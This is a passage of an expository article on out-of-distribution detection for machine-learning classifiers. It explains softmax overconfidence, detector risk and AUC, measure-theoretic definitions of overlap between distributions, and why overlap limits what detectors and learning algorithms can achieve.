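# Overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and what it means for detecting distribution shift

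## Background: detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system is in use, inputs that differ in kind from those it learned from. It mostly concerns classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual theory assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as the training examples, but in practice they often don't. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give the examples of self-driving cars that encounter new driving conditions and medical-image classifiers that receive scans from hospitals with different patients or protocols.

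An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution that produced the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other distribution, and in most of this literature its true label is not one the classifier can assign. The support of a distribution is roughly the region where its inputs fall, and its density at a point is how concentrated they are around that point. Two distributions overlap if inputs from both fall in a common region that is more than a shared boundary.

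Whether overlap is a problem depends on the task. A detector that judges single inputs can be error-free only if the two distributions don't overlap, because an input from the shared region could have come from either one. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that a lack of overlap doesn't guarantee success. Correcting for a shift, or measuring whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed, can require overlap, because the comparison needs similar inputs from both distributions.

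### Why a classifier always answers

In *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Capalbo, Letendre and colleagues (2026) trained four neural networks to identify plankton, using about 70,000 silhouettes of small sea animals and debris sorted into six classes. Each network labelled about 96% of the test images correctly. When the team ran one network on new video from the Gulf of Mexico, it rarely confused one real animal with another. But the video also contained camera artefacts and debris unlike anything in the training data, and the network gave each of these one of the six labels because it could output only those six. The team kept only labels with at least 70% confidence, but enough of these images still passed to inflate the animal counts by perhaps 25%, by their estimate.

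The cause is the way such a network arrives at an answer. Its last layer computes one number per class, f_1 to f_K, known as logits. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

The classifier outputs the class with the largest p_k. For any input, the p_k are shares among the listed classes, so the classifier always picks one of those classes and cannot output "none of these". Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes this as the closed-set assumption. A model trained on cats and dogs implicitly treats every input as a cat or a dog.

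A classifier often strongly favours one class even when the input is unlike its training data, because the exponential in the softmax magnifies small differences between logits. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the logits gives the leading class a probability of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. In tumour diagnosis, where this failure could be dangerous, a tumour type absent from the reference data may in rare cases still receive a high-confidence prediction, according to *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*.

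Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when almost any input to a ReLU network, a very common type, is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the top probability tends to 100%. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) on each. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually stays inside one region, where the gap between the leading logit and the others grows without limit. The proof needs inputs of unlimited size, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a maximum.

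Training also does not require a network to learn the features that distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without the features that tell cats from dogs. Its internal features for cats and dogs were therefore very similar, even though the pictures clearly differ, and a detector based on distances between those features did barely better than chance.

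### What a detector adds

A detector supplies the missing answer. It computes a score for each input, with higher meaning more ID-like, and compares that score with a threshold. Above the threshold it accepts the input and the classifier's label stands. Below it, the detector rejects the input as OOD, and the system can abstain or call a person. (Some authors run the scale the other way.)

A detector that uses a score threshold can make two kinds of error. In the plankton system, a real crustacean in an odd pose that scores 65% falls below the 70% threshold and is wrongly flagged, which is a false alarm. A camera artefact that scores 90% is accepted, which is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

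The score in that system, the largest softmax probability, is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. It can detect noise even when noise scores high, as it did in their own experiment, as long as real digits score higher. In about 90% of random pairs of one digit and one noise image, the digit scored higher. The method worked much less well with a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech. Newspaper words scored higher than words from weblogs in only 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

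In principle, the best score for detecting OOD inputs is the OOD density at the input divided by the ID density there. A detector rejects the input when this ratio is large, and no other score catches more OOD inputs at a given rate of false alarms. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) derive this score in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. A classifier's own uncertainty is a different quantity. It is high for a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, even though smudged digits may be ordinary ID inputs.

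Nobody building a detector knows the OOD density, and in the formal problem the learning algorithm sees only ID data. Developers can collect some odd images and train on those too, but Valdenegro-Toro argues that such a detector will probably do well on the kinds of oddity it has seen and fail on others, because the possible OOD inputs are almost endless. This fits the experience of the plankton team. They had given their networks two debris classes and added a filter for artefacts, but new oddities still got through. Capalbo and colleagues observe that training on known oddities only enlarges the set of ID images.

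### Risk, AUC and the unknown share of OOD inputs

Once in use, a classifier meets a mixture of both kinds of input. Garov and Chaudhuri write it as

D_α = (1 − α)·D_in + α·D_out

where D_in and D_out are the ID and OOD distributions and α is the OOD fraction, the share of OOD inputs among all those that arrive. Let R_in be the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects and R_out the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Its overall error rate is then the α-weighted risk:

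R_α = (1 − α)·R_in + α·R_out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a fuller version in which R_in also counts ID inputs given the wrong class label.

Suppose a plankton detector measures only an object's length. The known animals are spread evenly over lengths from 2 to 12 millimetres, and the debris evenly from 10 to 20. An object between 10 and 12 millimetres could be either, and a fifth of each group falls in that range. A lenient rule that accepts everything up to 12 millimetres has an R_in of 0 and an R_out of 0.2. A stricter rule that accepts only up to 10 millimetres has an R_in of 0.2 and an R_out of 0. If a tenth of the objects are debris, the lenient rule misclassifies 2% of all objects and the strict rule 18%. If nine tenths are debris, these error rates are swapped. No rule reaches zero error in either case, and choosing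 the better rule requires knowing α, the fraction of objects that are debris.

That knowledge is normally missing. Fang and colleagues point out that ID training data carry no information about α, which could be any value from 0 up to but not including 1. They therefore set a stricter requirement that, with enough data, a learning algorithm should come close to the lowest achievable risk for every α at once.

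The other standard measure, AUC, depends neither on α nor on any particular threshold. The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. There is an easier reading. Pick one ID input and one OOD input at random; AUC is the probability that the ID input gets the higher score s, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s(x_in) > s(x_out)) + ½·P(s(x_in) = s(x_out))

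Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector in the length example scores shorter objects as more ID-like. It can rank a pair wrongly only when both objects measure between 10 and 12 millimetres. This happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs, and half of those are ranked correctly by chance. The AUC is therefore 0.98, which is about as good as published results get, even though no detector can avoid errors on this task.

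Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUC is not ideal when one kind of input is far more common than the other. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector rejects 5% of ID inputs and misses 5% of OOD inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it rejects 95 of the 100 OOD inputs but also 495 ID inputs, so more than four in five of its rejections are false alarms. AUC doesn't reflect this, because it would be the same if half the inputs were OOD.

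A detector with a high AUC can also make confident mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested it on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, using the spread of its predicted probabilities as the score. The AUC was 0.97, but some garments received very low uncertainty and some malformed digits very high uncertainty. This overlap in scores does not mean that the two distributions of images overlap. A score reduces an image to one number, so a shoe and a seven can receive the same score even though no person would confuse them. A better score might still separate them. In the length example, no score could separate the overlapping inputs as long as length is the detector's only input.

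### Four tasks under one name

People who speak of "detecting distribution shift" may mean any of four tasks, and overlap matters differently to each.

The task so far has been to judge one input at a time. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames this as a statistical test of whether the input came from the training distribution or from another distribution in a family of candidates.

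Detecting a shift in a whole batch of inputs is often easier than judging a single input, and it can work even when the distributions overlap. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time have the same two possible outcomes, so one toss cannot settle which coin was used. After a hundred tosses there is little doubt, because the fair coin will have landed heads about 50 times and the other about 80. Statisticians use two-sample tests to detect such differences, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes several for medical systems.

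Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested both single-photograph and batch detection on the same shift. They trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on another, although they kept only classes that the two collections share. Six detectors that scored one photograph at a time reached AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 photographs generally detected the shift more often as the window grew, and the Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate even with 16. These rates cover only shifted windows, so they don't measure how often the tests raise false alarms. Batch tests also require the operator to wait for the window to fill, and they don't identify which photographs to distrust.

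Measuring a shift means finding out how large it is and what changed. A change in the inputs is called covariate shift, and a change in the labels that go with a given input is called concept shift. Suppose a diagnostic model learned from patients aged 20 to 60 and now serves patients aged 50 to 90. An analyst can directly check whether the same symptoms still indicate the same disease only for patients aged 50 to 60, the range the two groups share. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore looks for changes in the relation between inputs and labels only on shared inputs. It attributes part of a drop in performance to those changes and the rest to the change in the inputs themselves. Cruder measurements, such as the change in average age, don't require any overlap.

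Correcting for a shift means making the model work on the new inputs. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a common approach for covariate shift, which is to weight each training example by the density ratio, the new distribution's density at that input divided by the training distribution's. If patients of 55 are three times as common now as they were in the training data, each of their records counts three times. Where training records are scarce, the ratio can become very large and a few records can dominate the result. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory avoids this case by assuming that the ratio stays below a fixed bound or is known exactly.

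The hospital has no training record to reweight for a patient of 75. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists overlap with the training inputs as an assumption of domain adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a model to new inputs that have no labels yet. For patients outside the shared ages, the hospital must either trust the model's extrapolation or collect and label new records.

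## How overlap is defined with Radon–Nikodym densities

In the examples so far, overlap was a range of lengths or ages that two groups share. Images and other inputs with many dimensions need a more general definition, which the theory of OOD detection bases on comparing densities. The exact definition matters because two distributions can occupy the same region and still be perfectly distinguishable.

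The running example uses the plankton lengths, shifted and rescaled so that ID inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and OOD inputs over [0.8, 1.8]. Each interval has length 1, so each density equals 1 inside its own interval and 0 outside. Both densities are positive between 0.8 and 1. This range has length 0.2, so it contains a fifth of the ID inputs and a fifth of the OOD inputs, as before.

### Measures and densities

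A density only makes sense relative to some way of measuring the size of a set. Mathematicians call this a measure. Length is a measure for sets of numbers, area for regions of a plane, and counting for collections of separate points. A density of 1 on [0, 1] with respect to length means that any interval inside [0, 1] has a probability equal to its length. A fair die has a density of 1/6 at each face with respect to counting. In general, a distribution D has density f with respect to a measure μ if

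D(A) = ∫_A f dμ

for every set A that has a well-defined size, which includes every set in this section.

Some distributions have no density with respect to a given measure. For example, a distribution that always produces 0.5 has no density with respect to length. The set containing only 0.5 has length zero, so the integral of any function over it is zero, but its probability is 1. Absolute continuity rules this out. D is absolutely continuous with respect to μ if every set of μ-size zero also has D-probability zero.

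The measure must also be σ-finite, which means that the whole space divides into countably many pieces of finite size. Length meets this condition because the number line divides into intervals of length 1. Counting does not meet it when the space contains all real numbers, and then densities can fail to exist. For example, the even distribution on [0, 1] is absolutely continuous with respect to counting, since only the empty set has a count of zero. But each point x has a count of 1 and probability zero, so a density f would need f(x) × 1 = 0 at every x. The total probability would then be 0 instead of 1.

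By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, D has a density with respect to μ whenever μ is σ-finite and D is absolutely continuous with respect to μ. The density is unique except on sets of μ-size zero, called null sets. Johann Radon proved the theorem for ordinary n-dimensional space in 1913, and Otto Nikodym proved the general case in 1930.

### The definition, step by step

Fang and colleagues use these densities to define overlap. They take a σ-finite measure μ with respect to which the mixture of ID and OOD inputs is absolutely continuous. Let f_I and f_O be the densities of D_in and D_out with respect to μ. The points where both are positive form the set

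A_overlap = {x : f_I(x) > 0 and f_O(x) > 0}

The two distributions overlap if μ(A_overlap) > 0 for some such μ. In the running example, μ can be length, and A_overlap is the interval [0.8, 1].

Garov and Chaudhuri restate the definition, except that they require D_in and D_out each to be absolutely continuous with respect to μ, rather than only their mixture. The two versions are equivalent when the mixture includes both in-distribution and OOD inputs, because a set then has probability zero under the mixture only if it has probability zero under both D_in and D_out. They differ only when the OOD fraction is zero, which Fang and colleagues allow. The mixture is then just D_in, so its absolute continuity implies nothing about D_out.

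A_overlap must have positive size because whether it contains a single point can depend on an arbitrary choice of density. For example, suppose the two distributions are uniform on [0, 1] and [1, 2]. If both densities equal 1 at the endpoints of their intervals, both are positive at the point 1, so A_overlap contains that point. Changing f_O to 0 there alters no probability, so the new function is an equally valid density of the same distribution. A_overlap is then empty, but its size is zero in either case.

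As van der Vaart notes in *Contiguity* (1998), if A_overlap, the set where both densities are positive, has positive size under μ, then it also has positive probability under both distributions. A_overlap is made up of the part where f_I exceeds 1, the part where it lies between 1/2 and 1, the part where it lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on. At least one of these parts has positive size. Since f_I stays above some fixed positive number there, that part has positive ID probability. The same argument with f_O shows that A_overlap has positive OOD probability.

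Both densities must be taken with respect to the same measure. Suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and every OOD input is exactly 0.5. At 0.5, the ID density with respect to length is 1, and so is the OOD density with respect to counting. These two positive values don't establish overlap, because the first is a probability per unit of length and the second is a probability. An ID input equals 0.5 with probability zero, so the rule "reject only 0.5" has zero probability of error. Both densities can instead be defined with respect to length plus a count of the point 0.5. This measure assigns the point a size of 1, so the ID density there must be 0, and A_overlap is empty.

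A common measure always exists. One choice is the sum D_in + D_out, which appears in Carnegie Mellon University's *36-752, Spring 2018 Homework 2* (2018). Any set with measure zero under the sum has probability zero under each distribution, so both distributions are absolutely continuous with respect to the sum. The definition therefore applies to every pair of distributions.

### Overlap is the opposite of mutual singularity

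The choice of μ cannot create overlap, even though the definition requires only that some suitable μ exist. Overlap fails exactly when the two distributions are mutually singular, which means that some set B has probability 1 under D_in and probability 0 under D_out, and this condition does not depend on μ.

Suppose first that the distributions don't overlap, so μ(A_overlap) = 0. Let B be the set where f_I is positive. B has ID probability 1, because f_I is zero everywhere else. Its OOD probability is the integral of f_O over B. Only points where f_O is also positive contribute to this integral, and those points make up A_overlap, which has μ-measure 0. So B has OOD probability 0, and the distributions are mutually singular.

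Now suppose the two distributions are mutually singular, with B as the separating set. The part of A_overlap inside B has OOD probability 0, but f_O is positive there, so that part has μ-measure 0. The part outside B has ID probability 0, and f_I is positive there, so it also has μ-measure 0. Hence μ(A_overlap) = 0. This holds for every suitable μ, so if the overlap has positive measure under one choice of μ, it does under every choice.

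The size of A_overlap does depend on the measure. In the running example it is 0.2 with respect to length but 0.4 with respect to D_in + D_out, because each distribution contributes 0.2. The densities change to compensate, from 1 to 1/2 on the shared interval. The shared mass

∫ min(f_I, f_O) dμ

stays the same, since 1 × 0.2 and 1/2 × 0.4 both equal 0.2.

The total variation distance is 1 minus the shared mass, a formula that appears in lecture notes from UNC (2023). It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. In the running example the distance is 0.8, attained on the interval from 0 up to 0.8, which has ID probability 0.8 and OOD probability 0. The distance is 1 exactly when the distributions are mutually singular, which is an exercise in the Carnegie Mellon University homework. Other distances built from densities also do not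 depend on the choice of μ. Oosterhoff and van Zwet point this out for the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two densities.

Overlap is a much weaker condition than absolute continuity. Canay (2021), in *ECON 481 Lecture 7*, notes that two distributions can be neither mutually singular nor absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and the running example is such a pair. The Lebesgue decomposition, which Canay also sets out, divides D_out into a part where f_I is positive and a part where f_I is zero. Here the first part is the 0.2 of OOD mass on [0.8, 1], and the second is the 0.8 between 1 and 1.8. Overlap requires only that the first part has positive mass, while absolute continuity of D_out with respect to D_in requires that the second has no mass. ID probabilities give no information about the second part, so overlap alone is not enough for reweighting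 by the density ratio.

Overlap persists when inputs arrive in batches, but the shared mass shrinks quickly as the batch grows, which gives batch tests their advantage. Suppose a batch contains five independent inputs, all from D_in or all from D_out. The batch is ambiguous only if all five numbers fall between 0.8 and 1, which has probability 0.2^5 = 0.00032 under either distribution.

### Two Gaussians overlap everywhere

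A Gaussian distribution has positive density at every real number, so two Gaussians on the number line overlap however far apart their means are, and A_overlap is the whole line. But if both have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 10 apart, the shared mass is only about 6 parts in 10 million, so a detector that used both densities would almost never make a mistake.

Moving the means to about 2.56 apart raises the shared mass to 0.2, the same as in the running example. In that example, four fifths of each kind of input can be traced to one interval with certainty, and the rest are equally likely to have come from either because both densities equal 1. No input can be traced with certainty when the distributions are Gaussian. An input far to the left is overwhelmingly likely to come from the left-hand distribution, one halfway between the means is equally likely to come from either,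 and the odds change smoothly in between. The Gaussians are also absolutely continuous with respect to each other, unlike the intervals.

### Supports can meet without overlap

Many papers describe overlap in terms of supports instead of densities. A point belongs to the support of a distribution if every neighbourhood of the point has positive probability. For distributions on n-dimensional real space, the support is the smallest closed set that has probability 1, where a closed set is one that includes its boundary.

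If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, the distributions don't overlap, because the ID support has ID probability 1 and OOD probability 0 and can serve as the separating set B. The converse is false. The distributions on the touching intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] don't overlap, even though their supports share the point 1.

The two notions can differ by far more than a single point. Suppose ID inputs are again spread evenly over [0, 1], and every OOD input is a rational number. The rationals in [0, 1] can be listed as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on. Let the nth number on the list have OOD probability 1/2ⁿ, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every interval inside [0, 1], however short, contains rationals, so the OOD support is all of [0, 1], the same as the ID support.

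Yet the distributions are mutually singular. The rationals have OOD probability 1 but total length zero, because covering the nth rational with an interval of length ε/2ⁿ covers them all with a total length of at most ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. A detector that rejects rationals and accepts all other numbers would therefore have an error rate of zero. The densities show the same separation. If μ is length plus a count of the rationals in [0, 1], then f_I is 1 at the irrational numbers in [0, 1] and 0 at the rationals, while f_O is positive only at the rationals, so A_overlap is empty.

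The UNC notes give a less artificial example, in which the number of heads minus the number of tails in n fair coin tosses is divided by √n. As n grows, the distribution of the result approaches a standard Gaussian, and the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√n. The total variation distance nevertheless stays at 1 for every n, because the result can take only finitely many values and the Gaussian gives those values a total probability of zero. Two distributions can therefore look almost the same in a histogram and still not overlap.

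In two dimensions, suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and OOD inputs are spread evenly along a horizontal line segment that crosses the square at half its height. The OOD support lies entirely inside the ID support. But the segment has no area, so it has ID probability 0 and OOD probability 1, and the distributions are again mutually singular. To give both distributions densities, let μ of a set be its area plus the length of the part that lies on the segment. Then f_I is 1 on the square except on the segment, where it is 0, and f_O is 1 on the segment and 0 elsewhere. Similarly, if colour values vary continuously, exactly grey pictures have zero volume in the space of colour pictures, because the red, green and blue values of each pixel must be equal.

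Small changes can eliminate this kind of separation. If slight measurement noise spreads the OOD inputs evenly over a strip of height 0.01 around the segment, the strip has an area of 0.01, both densities are positive on it, and the shared mass becomes 0.01. Discarding information can increase the overlap even more. If the detector sees only the horizontal coordinate of each point, both distributions become uniform on [0, 1], and the detector can't distinguish them.

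Processing the inputs cannot remove an overlap. If a set of processed values separated the two distributions, the set of all original inputs that lead to those values would separate them too. A reversible change of scale, such as taking the logarithm of a length, neither creates nor removes overlap, though it can change which of two inputs has the higher density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) make the related point in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that inputs outside the ID support remain outside it after such a transformation.

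For many textbook distributions, the two notions agree. If both distributions have continuous densities with respect to length or area, and their supports share a region with an interior, then both densities are positive on a part of that region that has positive length or area. The notions also agree for inputs from a finite list, such as digital images of a fixed size with 256 brightness levels per colour. The support is then the set of images with positive probability, and two distributions overlap exactly when at least one exact image has positive probability under both.

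### Loose uses of "support"

Fang and colleagues define overlap through densities, but for detection without overlap they require the ID and OOD supports to be disjoint. The square and the segment don't overlap under the density definition, yet their supports are not disjoint, so they are covered by neither Fang and colleagues' results for overlapping distributions nor their results for disjoint supports. Garov and Chaudhuri also start by assuming disjoint supports for learning, and they define support as the closed set described above.

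That definition causes a problem in one of the paper's propositions, which states that if the ID and OOD distributions have "overlapping supports", no set of detection rules contains rules with error arbitrarily close to zero. Read literally, this is false for distributions on the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Their supports meet at 1, but the rule "accept anything below 1" has zero error. The proof uses A_overlap, however, so the proposition is correct if "overlapping supports" is replaced by overlap in the density sense.

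Zhang and colleagues come closer to the density definition. They say two distributions have overlapping support if an OOD input has a positive probability of landing in the support of the ID density, and they prove that every test then makes errors. The touching intervals don't overlap in this sense, because an OOD input equals 1 with probability zero. The result is correct if "support" means the points where the ID density is positive, with both densities taken with respect to the same measure, but it fails for closed supports. For example, if we swap the roles in the rationals example, ID inputs are rationals and OOD inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. Every OOD input lands in the closed ID support, but the rule "accept only rationals" still has an error rate of zero.

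Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use closed supports to show when a common measure of concept shift breaks down. If part of the new distribution's support lies outside the training support, some new inputs fall in a region with zero training probability. The training distribution doesn't determine the label probabilities there, so their average over the new inputs can take arbitrary values. The argument is sound, but matching supports would not prevent the problem. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], and the new distribution gives positive probability to every rational number in [0, 1] and none to any other number. The supports are identical, but every new input falls in a set with zero training probability. Absolute continuity of the new distribution with respect to the training distribution would prevent the problem.

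## The view that overlap defeats detection

The case that overlap defeats detection has two parts. First, overlap sets a minimum error rate, even for a detector designed with full knowledge of both distributions. Second, when the OOD fraction α is unknown, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to get close to that minimum, however much ID data it receives.

### The error floor

A detector accepts some set of inputs, A, and rejects the rest. In terms of the densities f_I and f_O, its α-weighted risk is

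R_α = ∫_(outside A) (1 − α)·f_I dμ + ∫_A α·f_O dμ

Each point x contributes (1 − α)·f_I(x) if the detector rejects it and α·f_O(x) if the detector accepts it. The best detector has the smaller contribution at every point, so the lowest possible risk is

∫ min((1 − α)·f_I, α·f_O) dμ

This is the error floor. If α is strictly between 0 and 1, the smaller contribution is positive exactly where both densities are positive, so the floor is positive if and only if the distributions overlap. When α is 1/2, the floor is half the shared mass. Garov and Chaudhuri use the same integral in their proof about overlapping supports, which the previous section discussed.

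In the running example, ID inputs cover [0, 1] evenly and OOD inputs cover [0.8, 1.8]. Only the interval from 0.8 to 1 contributes to the floor, and both densities equal 1 there, so the floor is 0.2 × min(α, 1 − α). It peaks at 0.1 when half of all inputs are OOD, and it is 0.02 when a tenth are. The AUC of 0.98 from the plankton example is the best possible, because no score can rank pairs from the shared interval better than chance.

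Two Gaussians behave a little differently. Suppose ID inputs have mean 0, OOD inputs have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio f_O/f_I at a point x is exp(2x − 2), so the best detector rejects every input above the threshold

t = 1 + ½·ln((1 − α)/α)

If α is 1/2, the threshold is 1, halfway between the means. About 16% of ID inputs lie above it and about 16% of OOD inputs lie below it, so the floor is about 0.16. The best AUC is about 0.92, which is the probability that a random OOD input is larger than a random ID input.

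When OOD inputs are rarer, the best detector rejects fewer inputs. At α = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 2.1, and the detector raises a false alarm on 1.8% of ID inputs and misses 54% of OOD inputs. Its total error rate is 7%, compared with 10% for a system that accepts everything. At α = 0.01, it misses 90% of OOD inputs and reduces the total error rate only from 1% to 0.95%. The AUC is 0.92 throughout, so a detector can have a good AUC and still barely reduce the number of errors.

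### No score works against every OOD distribution

Zhang and colleagues proved two results about detectors that score one input at a time. One, discussed in the previous section, is that every such detector makes errors if the ID and OOD supports overlap. When overlap is defined through densities, this is the same result as the positive error floor. They compare it to ordinary classification, where even the best possible classifier makes errors if two classes share inputs. They use the result in arguing that the standard image data sets probably don't overlap.

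Their other result applies to every score, including those computed from the exact ID density. If a score gives the same value to different inputs often enough, there is some OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. On that distribution, it rejects equal shares of ID and OOD inputs at every threshold, so its AUC is 0.5.

The proof shifts probability between inputs that have the same score. For example, suppose the ID inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with probability 1/4, and the score is high for 1 and 2 and low for 3 and 4. Now halve the probabilities of 1 and 3, then rescale all four so that they sum to 1. The numbers 1 and 3 then have probability 1/6 each, and 2 and 4 have probability 1/3 each. This is a different distribution, but half of its inputs still get the high score, so the score can't be used to distinguish it from the original. Zhang and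 colleagues do the same for general distributions, multiplying the ID density by a constant between 0 and 1 on part of each set of equal-scoring inputs and then rescaling.

The result does not apply to a score that gives every input its own value. But once the operator fixes a threshold, the detector has only two possible outputs, and many different inputs again get the same one. An OOD distribution can then cause a worse failure than the proof requires, since the detector may accept all of its inputs as in-distribution.

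Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score can do better on some OOD distributions only by doing worse on others. Researchers therefore need to specify which OOD distributions matter before they compare detectors. The result does not mean that there is an OOD distribution on which every score fails. In the example with four numbers, a score that separates odd from even numbers does better than chance, because odd numbers make up half of the ID inputs but only a third of the OOD inputs.

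### An example with Gaussians in the plane

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard Gaussian distribution in the plane. Its density depends only on the distance from the origin:

log p(x₁, x₂) = −log 2π − (x₁² + x₂²)/2

They use this log-density as the score, so a detector accepts points near the origin and rejects distant ones. They construct two OOD distributions by moving points from the original Gaussian without changing their distance from the origin.

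The first OOD distribution comes from flipping the sign of x₂ whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, which puts all the points in the upper-right and lower-left quarters of the plane. The second comes from moving every point onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. Both changes keep each point's distance from the origin the same, so the scores have the same distribution as before and the AUC is 0.5. Any other score that depends on the ID density alone fails in the same way.

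This score fails on the two distributions for different reasons. The sign-flipped distribution overlaps with the Gaussian. Its density is twice the Gaussian density in two quarters of the plane and zero in the others, so the shared mass is 1/2. A detector that rejects those two quarters catches every OOD input, but it also rejects half of the ID inputs. At α = 1/2 it misclassifies a quarter of all inputs, and no detector can do better. The best possible AUC is 0.75.

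The diagonal distribution and the Gaussian don't overlap at all, because they are mutually singular, like the square and the segment in the previous section. The log-density score is useless here, but the rule "reject points on the diagonal" makes no errors, so the failure is due entirely to the score.

The supports overlap in Zhang and colleagues' sense, so this case also confirms that their result on overlapping supports holds only if both densities are taken with respect to the same measure.

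### A wrong model can beat the true one

If the distributions don't overlap, the exact ID density is a perfect detection score because it is positive for ID inputs and zero for OOD inputs, as long as both densities are defined with respect to the same measure. If they do overlap, a detector that uses the exact ID density may do worse than one that uses an incorrect density.

In the running example, the true ID density is 1 everywhere on [0, 1], so as a score it does not distinguish the safe interval below 0.8 from the shared interval above it. A fifth of OOD inputs tie with every ID input, and the AUC is 0.90. A model that fits the ID data worse, with a density of 1.1 below 0.8 and 0.6 between 0.8 and 1, ranks the safe interval above the shared one and raises the AUC to the maximum of 0.98. For the Gaussians with means 0 and 2, the true ID density also falls short of the best score. Its AUC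 is about 0.86 rather than 0.92, because it gives very low inputs the same low scores as very high ones.

Zhang and colleagues give a general version of the argument. The best score for detecting OOD inputs is the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density, so a model whose density is proportional to that ratio outperforms the true ID density whenever the two densities rank inputs differently.

They also tested the idea with Glow, a type of generative model that computes a density for any image. They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and treated the model as the ID distribution so they knew the exact ID density. They then trained a smaller Glow model on 40,000 images generated by the first, and stopped early so that it would be inaccurate. With photographs of celebrities as OOD inputs, the exact density gave an AUC of 0.96 and the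 inaccurate model gave 0.98. The inaccurate model assigned densities lower than the exact ones to both kinds of image, but the drop was larger for the celebrity photographs.

Zhang and colleagues infer that these distributions overlap from the fact that the original model gives every face a positive density. This doesn't quite prove overlap, since the faces could still occupy zero volume. The experiment does show that a model that describes ID data better isn't necessarily a better detector, but it used only one OOD data set, so it doesn't show that bad models usually help.

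### The linear condition

The error floor describes the best detector for a known α. Fang and colleagues ask a harder question, which is whether an algorithm can learn to approach the floor from ID data alone. They consider a family of ID–OOD pairs and a set of rules h that the algorithm can choose from. Let A(S) be the rule that the algorithm picks after training on a random sample S of n ID examples. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

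E_S[R_α(A(S)) − inf_h R_α(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

The expression inf_h R_α(h) is the lowest risk that the available rules can reach or approach, so the left side is the average excess risk. The same bound ε(n) must hold for every pair in the family and every α from 0 to 1.

Fang and colleagues proved that learning is impossible unless every pair satisfies what they call the linear condition:

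inf_h R_α(h) = (1 − α)·inf_h R_in(h) + α·inf_h R_out(h)

The left side uses a single rule for the whole mixture, while the right side can use one rule to minimise the ID risk and a different one to minimise the OOD risk. The two sides are equal only if a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both minima at once.

The condition is necessary because the ID training data do not depend on α, so neither does the rule that the algorithm picks. The algorithm's average risk is

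(1 − α)·E_S[R_in(A(S))] + α·E_S[R_out(A(S))]

This is a straight line when plotted against α. More data can move the line, but it stays straight. An algorithm can therefore approach the lowest possible risk at every α only if the lowest risk also forms a straight line.

Under overlap, that graph is bent. The simplest case has one ID class and no restriction on the rules. The rule "accept all" has an ID risk of zero and "reject all" has an OOD risk of zero, so the right side of the linear condition is zero for every α. The left side is the error floor, which is positive for every α strictly between 0 and 1. In the running example, the lowest risk rises from 0 at α = 0 to 0.1 at α = 1/2, and falls back to 0 at α = 1.

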